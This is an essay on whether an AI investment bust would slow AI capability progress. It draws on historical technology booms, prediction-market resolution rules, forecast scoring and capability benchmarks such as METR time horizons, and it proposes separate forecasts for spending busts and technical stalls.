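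A bust can also harm technologies that had no part in the boom. Howell and colleagues, who include Richard Townsend, cite his research on venture firms that had invested heavily in information technology before 2000. After the crash, these firms were more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. Venture funding for biotechnology also appears to have fallen nationally, even though its share of American venture capital rose from 4% in 1999–2000 to 11% in 2003–2004, according to *Industry, Technology, and the Global Marketplace*, a chapter of the National Science Board's statistical report. Total venture capital fell from about $100 billion in 2000 to roughly $20 billion in 2003, which suggests that biotechnology's portion fell from about $4 billion to about $2 billion.

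All these estimates depend on what the bust is compared with. Gompers and Lerner (2003) wrote *Short-Term America Revisited?* after venture investment had more than halved in a few quarters, and they thought many of the gloomy predictions were overstated. Too much money in a boom goes to near-identical companies. In the early 1980s, venture capitalists backed 19 disk-drive makers. The average listed disk-drive company then lost 68% of its value in little over a year, but disk drives kept improving throughout the decade. The same two economists had earlier found that doubling the money flowing into venture funds raised the price of deals by 7–21% without changing how often they succeeded, so some of the money that disappears in a bust had only been pushing up prices.

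Gompers and Lerner worried more about long slumps. American venture capitalists raised no new funds in 1975, and Gompers and Lerner think the shortage of venture capital that decade did real damage. The Kauffman Foundation's *Declining business dynamism in the US high technology sector* finds signs that Americans started fewer high-technology companies after 2000, though the decline could have many causes. The management magazine *strategy+business* argued that the dot-com era produced too few new companies, because the crash cut off funding while much of the internet was still unexplored.

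The economist Randall Morck goes further in defending manias. Companies normally invest too little in innovation, because their competitors get much of the benefit. Morck argues that a mania may partly correct this, even though most investors lose money. If he is right, a bust that returns research to its normal level leaves it too low.

### The study of 51 innovations

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) found bubbles in 73% of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. This widely repeated statistic seems to offer a broader test. The article *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* mentions an unnamed study with matching numbers, in which 37 of 51 innovations led to bubbles.

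The researchers defined a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a fall, and used statistical tests to look for one in the shares of companies that brought each innovation to market. Bubbles were larger when an innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it made other products more valuable, as smartphones did for apps. Companies also raised more money from shareholders during larger bubbles.

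The shares did better than the market from the start of a bubble to its end, though an investor who bought at the top could still have lost nearly everything. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a press release from the journal's publisher, presents the shares' better performance as a sign that the innovations added value to the economy despite the bubbles.

The study measures share prices, not technical progress, so it can't show whether the 37 innovations improved faster or slower after their bubbles burst. It also includes only innovations that companies brought to market and that turned out to be important. This restriction is clearer in an earlier version, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), which covers 16 "epochal" innovations, all commercialised by private companies. A technology that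 was abandoned when its investors left would probably not have made either list.

### Technologies that stalled when the money left

Any history of famous technologies makes surviving a bust look too common, because it leaves out technologies that disappeared and were forgotten. Suppose 20 technologies lose their investors, and 12 recover while eight disappear. Fifty years later, most people can name only the 12, and they conclude that technologies always survive a bust.

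The telecoms bust may have set satellite internet back by many years. In the 1990s Teledesic, whose backers included Bill Gates, planned to provide fast internet from hundreds of satellites in low orbit. Two companies that offered satellite telephone calls went bankrupt, the telecoms bust made money scarce, and Teledesic stopped work on its satellites in 2002. Nobody offered a service of that kind to the public until SpaceX's Starlink did in 2020.

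The 18-year gap was partly due to a lack of money, but rockets also had to become much cheaper. Still, the technology was unusually vulnerable to a bust because a network in low orbit needs a large number of satellites before it can offer anyone a continuous connection. While a railway company can open 20 miles of track and sell tickets, the satellite network had no customers whose payments could sustain it through the bust.

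Fuel made from grass, straw and wood waste stalled in the same years that solar power took off. In 2007 Congress set a target of a billion gallons for 2013, but producers made less than a million. KiOR, one of the most prominent start-ups, went bankrupt in 2014. Investors probably left because the technology failed, since companies couldn't get their plants to work reliably at full size. If I had picked this fuel instead of solar panels to represent clean energy, the case would have supported the opposite conclusion.

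Historians can reduce the problem by choosing cases before looking at their outcomes. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland studied 58 technology booms, including some that did not end in a crash. The journalist Brian Merchant, interviewed by Hendrix (2025) in *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, applied their method to AI with Goldfarb's help. The two thought the closest parallels were radio broadcasting and aviation in the 1920s. In both, investors were sure the technology would matter but had little idea how it would make money.

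Radio and aviation both did well after the crash of 1929. Radio adoption rose from about 40% of American households in 1930 to about 80% in 1940. Aircraft technology improved a great deal. The Ford Trimotor, a leading airliner of the late 1920s, cruised at a little over 100 miles an hour. The Douglas DC-3, which first flew in 1935, cruised at about 200 and carried more passengers. Aviation is the best example here of rapid technical progress after a bust, although government contracts to carry mail helped keep the airlines in business.

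The technologies that survived already had paying customers, or a government willing to act as one, when investors left. AI has paying customers too, so railways are a fairer comparison than Teledesic. The next generation of AI systems is a little more like Teledesic, since a developer may have to spend billions of dollars before it can sell anything. But developers can build somewhat larger models each time and sell each one.

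### How far the comparison with AI holds

The booms left different things behind, and different people paid for the improvements that followed.

| | What the boom left | How long it lasts | Who paid for later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Track, bridges and tunnels | Decades or longer | Railway companies, out of fares and freight |
| Telecoms | Fibre and ducts | Decades | Equipment makers and network operators, on much smaller budgets |
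| Solar power | Factories and installed panels | About 25 years for panels | Manufacturers, with heavily subsidised customers |
| AI, if a bust came | Chips, data centres and power supply | A few years for chips, decades for buildings | Probably the richest technology companies and AI's paying customers |

Chips last only years, so those left over from an AI boom would lose value much faster than railway track or fibre. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that a glut of "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" would let newcomers challenge the big technology companies, which can afford the latest hardware. Newcomers could still use cheap old chips to serve customers, as the buyers of cheap fibre did, and this would help AI adoption.

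Chips left over from a bust could run the experiments that lead to better AI systems, whereas spare railway track didn't help engineers design better locomotives. AI researchers might therefore be better placed early in a bust than railway engineers were. Later, their dependence on compute would be a disadvantage. AI researchers have relied on a rapidly growing supply of compute, and a bust would slow that growth, while a railway engineer in 1855 could improve the firebox however little track his company was adding.

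Between the boom years and the 1850s, the growth rate of the railway network fell by nearly three-quarters, from 18% to 4.5% a year. Passengers still saw new lines open every year, and few would have said that the railways had stalled. If growth in the compute stock slowed in the same proportion, in logarithmic terms, it would drop from 150% a year to about 28%, which is roughly what would happen if companies halved the computing power they add each year. An AI bust could therefore cause a severe capability slowdown even if, as with the railways, the number of customers kept rising every year.

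## How to forecast market busts and technical stalls separately

AI shares can crash while AI systems improve quickly, and a fall in spending could severely slow AI progress without stopping it. A forecast that "an AI winter will begin by 2028" is therefore hard to judge without *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding whether it came true. Existing criteria for AI winters and AI bubbles use very different tests, including share prices, revenue and the wording of news reports, and these tests give different answers at the end of 2026.

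### What existing questions measure

One of the older questions is on Metaculus, a site that collects and scores forecasts. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked for the index's value at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters' combined prediction was −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Whether that gap of 0.132 is small depends on the scale of the index. Nobody can tell from −0.5 alone whether funding, research, or both had changed. Metaculus also has separate questions on yearly investment in AI companies and on the world's AI computing capacity, which are easier to interpret.

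In March 2025 someone proposed a question about share prices to a forecasting platform run by RAND, an American research institute. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) would define a burst as a fall of at least 30% in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." The proposal has no fixed list of companies, and Anthropic had no public share price until two weeks after the election. Nvidia was about 16% below its peak just after the election and about 32% below it by 13 November. Judged by Nvidia alone, the fall reached 30% little more than a week too late to count. The proposer also expected that a burst might not be clear until 6–12 months afterwards, so election day may be too early to settle the question.

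Press coverage also matters on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its question *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* resolves as "yes" only if at least three major financial news outlets call a downturn an "AI bubble burst", an "AI crash" or something equivalent, and blame it mainly on AI. In addition, either three leading AI companies must stay at least 30% below their peak share prices for three months, or venture funding and valuations in AI must fall for two quarters. Traders put the chance at 39% in April 2026.

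This question was still undecided in early December. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October and had fallen 47.5% by 20 November. A 31% jump the following Monday left them about 31% below the peak, and a further 2% rise would have restarted the three months that the fall had to last. The news outlets would also have to agree on a cause. Bomey mentions tighter credit, doubts about AI spending, votes against data centres, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and an investigation of its accounting. One trader had worried that a few newspapers could decide the question by adopting a dramatic story about a brief panic, and the question's creator then clarified how long the fall had to last.

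Polymarket, where people bet real money, ignores the press. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* reproduces its list of six events, any three of which count as a burst if they happen within a set period:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their record.
- A fund that holds chip shares closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company buys OpenAI.
- The rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, falls to $1 an hour for five days.
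- One of five other hardware suppliers, such as the chip maker TSMC, closes 50% below its record.

The copy of the rules in Betapoly's *AI bubble burst by* adds that three of the events must happen "regardless of reporting" of a downturn. On 10 October, four days after Nvidia's peak, traders put the chance of a burst by the end of the year at 6%, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

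Six weeks later, Nvidia's share price came close to meeting its condition. It closed at $145.98 on 19 November (Xplisset, 2026, *Did the AI Bubble Just Pop?*), then fell 14% the next day, to about $6 above the halfway mark. But neither developer had gone bankrupt and nobody had bought OpenAI, so all three of the other conditions would have had to hold, including a $1 chip rent at a time when Anthropic was paying extra for spare chips.

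### The $5,000 to $25,000 bet

Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Abramovitch pays Ellen $25,000 if it does, and Ellen pays Abramovitch $5,000 if it doesn't. They defined a crash as at least two of three events:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

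Ellen risked $5,000 to win $25,000, so he would break even if his chance of winning were 5/(5 + 25), or about 17%. He thought it was roughly 25% and Abramovitch thought it was about 4%, so both expected to make money. By their own estimates, Ellen's average gain was 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500, and Abramovitch's was $3,800.

Abramovitch has won, barring an extraordinary revision of the accounts. OpenAI was already taking in about $5.5 billion a year at the end of 2024, and Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures put two conditions out of reach, so Nvidia's sales can't change the result. In early December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). OpenAI could miss those targets badly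 and still take in many times $1.6 billion.

The bet was a poor test of what Ellen believed. He thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment, while subscription revenue mostly held up. If all of that had happened, he would have been right about the crash and still have lost $5,000. He had first suggested measures of investment, but Abramovitch wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider market, so they compromised on revenue. Abramovitch's concern was reasonable, because interest rates did contribute to the falls of late 2026.

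"Winter" can also refer to capability alone. The Manifold question *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* resolves as "yes" if people take significant action to pause AI and its abilities appear to stop improving for at least 12 months, so a market crash alone wouldn't count.

| Test | What it measures | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND proposal | A 30% fall in AI shares by the midterms | No, judging by Nvidia, but yes ten days later |
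| Manifold, bubble | A lasting fall in shares or start-up funding, plus press coverage | Undecided |
| Polymarket | Any three of six events, mostly falls in share prices | Not met |
| Ellen and Abramovitch | Revenue | No crash |
| Grunewald's threshold | A halving of yearly AI investment | Not met |
| Manifold, deliberate winter | A pause in capability that people cause on purpose | Not met |

Most of the answers are some form of "no", but for unrelated reasons. If Nvidia's shares had fallen ten days earlier, the RAND proposal would have resolved as "yes", but the bet wouldn't have been affected. No one could have learned from any of the market tests that AI had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

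### Three forecasts instead of one

A forecaster can avoid this confusion by estimating three probabilities: that spending falls by a stated amount before a stated date, that progress in capability slows or stalls by a later date, and that progress stalls if spending falls that much by then.

Some evidence suggests that skill at one kind of forecast doesn't carry over to the other. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict several measures for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On a set of machine-learning research problems, the forecast was a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13. But the same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

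Part of that miss came from the question, which gave a starting figure that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that even with an up-to-date figure, the growth of 2–3× a year that many respondents expected would have led them to predict at most about $19 billion. A single question combining benchmark scores with revenue would have hidden that respondents predicted the scores well but the revenue badly.

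Suppose a forecaster thinks a technical stall has a 15% chance. If AI stalls, an investment bust is 80% likely. If it doesn't, a bust is still 40% likely, because of interest rates, overbuilding or something else. These numbers are only for illustration. They give four joint outcomes:

| | Stall | No stall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bust | 12% | 34% | 46% |
| No bust | 3% | 51% | 54% |
| Total | 15% | 85% | 100% |

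The top left figure is 0.15 × 0.8, or 12%, and the one beside it is 0.85 × 0.4, or 34%. Together they give a 46% chance of a bust. A stall accompanies only 12 of every 46 busts, or 26%. If stalls are fairly unlikely and busts have other causes, we should expect most busts to happen without a stall, even if a stall would almost guarantee a bust.

Some sites allow bets on conditional questions. Manifold's *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat* resolves as "N/A" if its condition fails, so traders gain or lose only if the condition holds. A question about a stall after a bust could work the same way. Traders who think a bust is unlikely may not bother with it, since their money would be stuck for years and then probably refunded. A forecaster can instead estimate the chance of a bust with a stall and divide it by the chance of a bust.

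### How one forecast gets two scores

Forecasting sites often score a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Now suppose the forecaster in the example merely says that an "AI winter" has a 46% chance, and a bust comes without a stall. Under a market rule, the winter happened and the score is

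(1 − 0.46)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.29

Under a capability rule, it didn't happen and the score is

(0 − 0.46)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.21

The same forecast of the same events scored worse than a coin toss under one rule and better under the other. The score therefore depended more on how the rule was written than on the forecaster's skill.

With separate forecasts, the 46% for a bust scores 0.29, the 15% for a stall scores about 0.02, and the 26% for a stall given a bust scores 0.07. These scores show that the forecaster was right to keep the two apart. If the example's probabilities are correct, using 46% instead of 15% on a capability question would worsen the average score over many similar cases from 0.13 to 0.22. That loss of accuracy is large compared with the usual differences between good forecasters.

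### Why the 26% isn't the effect of the bust

In the example, learning that a bust has happened raises the chance of a stall from 15% to 26%. The chance rises because stalls help to bring on busts, so stalls are more common in futures with a bust than in futures overall. The bust doesn't cause any of the increase, because the example includes no way for lost money to slow AI.

If a government could prevent every bust by lending AI companies whatever they needed, the chance of a stall would still be 15%. An official who compared the 26% chance of a stall when there is a bust with the 6% chance when there isn't (3 out of 54) might wrongly expect the loans to cut the risk by 20 points.

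Lost funding probably would slow AI, so a more realistic example should include both links. Suppose a bust also causes a stall in 10% of the bust futures where AI would otherwise have kept advancing. That moves 3.4 points from "bust, no stall" to "bust, stall". The chance of a stall given a bust becomes 15.4/46, or 33%, and the overall chance of a stall rises to 18.4%. Preventing busts would now lower the chance of a stall by 3.4 points, still far less than a comparison of busts with non-busts would suggest.

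To estimate the effect of a bust, a forecaster can ask about busts caused by something outside AI, such as a war or a rise in interest rates. In the example, the chance of a stall after such a bust would be 15% if lost money did no harm, and 23.5% with the added 10% effect. The bust alone accounts for the difference. Busts with a purely external cause are hard to find, because lenders who face higher interest rates usually withdraw first from the projects they already doubted.

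### Measures of spending

Capital expenditure by named companies is probably the best measure of a bust, because it reflects actual spending rather than investors' mood. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes a simple question on whether Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would together spend at least 30% more in 2026 than in 2025. Traders gave this an 87% chance in June. The companies' forecasts in October implied a rise of about 78%.

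A usable rule would count a bust when their combined capital expenditure over any four consecutive quarters falls at least 50% below its highest earlier four-quarter total. Using four quarters prevents one late delivery from counting as a bust. The rule should also state whether finance leases count. Asking the same question with a 25% threshold would also help, because a forecast of 30% for the smaller fall and 8% for the larger one is much more informative than either probability alone.

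This measure covers only four very rich companies, which don't represent the whole industry. They could keep building even if every neocloud closed. Their totals also include spending unrelated to AI and leave out many leased data centres.

Chip sales cover more buyers, but their growth depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The definition of capacity matters too. Epoch AI's *Publications*, which lists this estimate, also lists one that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

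Chip revenue can mislead in a different way. If the average price falls from $30,000 to $20,000 and buyers take 10% more chips, the maker's revenue falls by 27% even though AI developers get more computing power. Researchers would benefit from what the chip maker's shareholders would experience as a bust. A forecasting question about sales should therefore be stated in terms of computing power, usually as the equivalent number of H100s, even though outsiders can only estimate it.

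Developers' own spending on compute is closer to what determines their progress. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI. But few developers publish accounts, and a total for compute doesn't show how much went to research and how much to serving customers.

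Chip rents are more useful for diagnosing a bust than for defining one. Goldman Sachs watches them as an early sign of overcapacity, according to Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*. But rents may rise in a bust that starts with tight credit, and Polymarket's $1 condition would miss such a bust.

Share prices are easiest to check, but they are a weak measure of spending. One company's price can also collapse for reasons that the question's writers didn't foresee. In June 2026, Manifold's traders were 97% sure that Jensen Huang would remain Nvidia's chief executive without interruption until the end of the year. He was out by November, if only briefly, and Nvidia's shares plunged that month although the company had just raised its revenue outlook for 2027.

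### Measures of capability

The time horizon is the most intuitive measure, since people understand the difference between an hour's work and a week's. But it mostly covers programming and similar tasks, which AI companies focus on, so it could keep rising after progress elsewhere stopped, or stall while progress elsewhere continued.

METR also changes its methods from time to time. One correction to its statistical model lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% reduction cancels about 1.3 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, but almost four months of progress if it doubles once a year. Revisions therefore distort forecasts most when AI progress has slowed.

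The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, combining many benchmarks. It estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so it can compare systems tested on different benchmarks. Suppose one system scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one, and a second system, tested only on the hard one, scores 50%. The index would rank the second system higher.

The leading system scored 154 on the index in December 2025, according to Manifold. It is hard to say how much another six points would help someone who uses the system for work. New benchmarks can also change the scores of old systems, and Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026. Forecasters should specify a version of the index and use it for both the starting and final scores.

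Tests on real work come closer to measuring what most people want to know. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six systems on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its index. But these tests are small and expensive, and they depend on the marker's judgement, so they are better for checking the other measures than for settling a bet.

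A forecaster could reasonably count a slowdown only when both the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index show one. This gives some protection against an error in either measure, but developers aim at many of the same benchmarks, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

### Defining a slowdown against the earlier trend

A capability question should compare progress with what came before. Let *d* be the earlier doubling time of the time horizon, *T* the length of the period under test, and *H*<sub>0</sub> and *H*<sub>1</sub> the horizons at its start and end. Then

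*r* = (*d*/*T*) × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*<sub>1</sub>/*H*<sub>0</sub>)

is the pace of progress relative to the earlier trend. The logarithm counts how many times the horizon doubled, and *T*/*d* is how many times it should have doubled. If the horizon used to double every four months and then rises from 16 hours to 64 in two years, it has doubled twice instead of six times, and *r* is 0.33.

One could call anything below 0.5 a slowdown. A sensible rule for a stall is a rise of less than 25% in a year, since METR's correction shows that smaller changes may be artifacts of the statistics. Both cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but forecasters can use them if they know them in advance.

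The choice of *d* matters more. *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, plots a doubling time of seven months, a more recent one of 3.5 months, and a path on which growth returns to the seven-month pace by the end of 2026. That path has an *r* of exactly 0.5, the borderline of a slowdown, if *d* is 3.5 months, but it shows no slowdown if *d* is seven months. Two people could therefore apply the same formula to the same data and disagree, so the question has to fix *d* on the day it opens.

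The recent trend is probably the better baseline for studying a bust, because it shows what developers were achieving with boom-time spending. The longer-term trend is better for judging only whether AI is still advancing quickly by historical standards. According to the post, progress on Epoch AI's index also became about twice as fast in early 2024, so the faster recent trend probably isn't just an artefact of METR's tasks.

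The capability question should also close two or three years after the market question, because lead times delay the effect of spending cuts on capabilities. If the market question closes in December 2028, the capability question could cover 2029 and 2030. If both closed in 2028, the capability question would mostly test systems that developers had trained on chips bought during the boom.

A long period that includes the boom would hide a slowdown too. If the horizon doubles every four months in 2027 and 2028, and then once a year in 2029 and 2030, it doubles eight times in four years, or once every six months on average. That gives an *r* of 0.67, which is not a slowdown by the rule above. Over the last two years alone, *r* is 0.33. If a bust might come at any point in a long window, it is better to start the test period a year after spending first crosses the threshold, and to use a fixed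 period only if no bust occurs.

### When the benchmark runs out

Progress can seem to stop because a benchmark has become too easy. Suppose each new system makes half as many errors as the last, so scores rise from 60% to 80%, 90% and then 95%. The gains shrink from 20 points to 10 and then 5, so a chart of the scores flattens out even though the error rate keeps halving. After two more systems, the score would be almost 99%, with little room left to improve.

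Flawed questions also limit how high a score can go. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified are probably faulty, so a perfect system might score only 90–95%. Forecasters who expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025 were too optimistic, since the best score was 80.9%, but a forecast of 97% could have been wrong even with a perfect system.

Time horizons have the same problem at the top of their range. In January 2026, METR increased its tasks from 170 to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in those that take people at least eight hours, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). There are still so few of these long tasks that success or failure on two or three can noticeably change the estimate for a leading system. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A month later, Manifold's traders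 gave a 96% chance that METR's figure would exceed 20 hours during the year.

A capability question should therefore name a successor for any benchmark on which systems might reach the maximum score. It could also count a flat score as a stall only if the best systems still fail a minimum share of the valid tasks, such as a quarter. If they fail fewer and no successor exists, it is unknown whether progress has stalled, and the site should cancel the question instead of resolving it as a stall.

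### When developers withhold their best systems

Public tests can only cover systems that testers can use. A developer might keep its best system private because it considers the system dangerous, wants it for its own research, or lacks the chips to serve customers. The last reason would be more likely in a bust that began with tight credit. Public progress could then slow just when a forecaster expected it to, even though the technology was still advancing.

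Suppose the time horizon of a developer's best internal system doubles every four months, and over one year the delay between finishing a system and releasing it grows from three months to nine. The public sees only six months' worth of progress that year, so the horizon of released systems doubles 1.5 times instead of three, and *r* is 0.5. If the delay grew from three months to 15, public progress would stop for the whole year, and anyone applying a rule based on released systems would record a stall.

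The delay can't grow forever, and competition pushes developers to release what they have. Forecasters can also overestimate secrecy. In the AI Digest survey, many forecasters expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, for fear of scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, but the reported result was 82%. This is only indirect evidence that developers won't hold back their best work, because it concerns published test scores rather than released systems.

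The remedy is to ask separate questions about released and internal systems. Someone deciding whether to retrain for another job needs to know about released systems, while an official planning for dangerous AI needs to know about internal ones. Published tests can answer the question about released systems. For internal systems, a forecaster has to rely on what developers disclose or on outsiders with access, such as the METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic.

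*Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" for questions that no published number can settle. This is a group that judges the outcome from the available evidence. Its members would need access to several leading developers and should say in advance what they will do if a company redacts important parts of what it shares. If the council can't see enough to judge, it should decline to answer, and forecasters should lose no points on the question.
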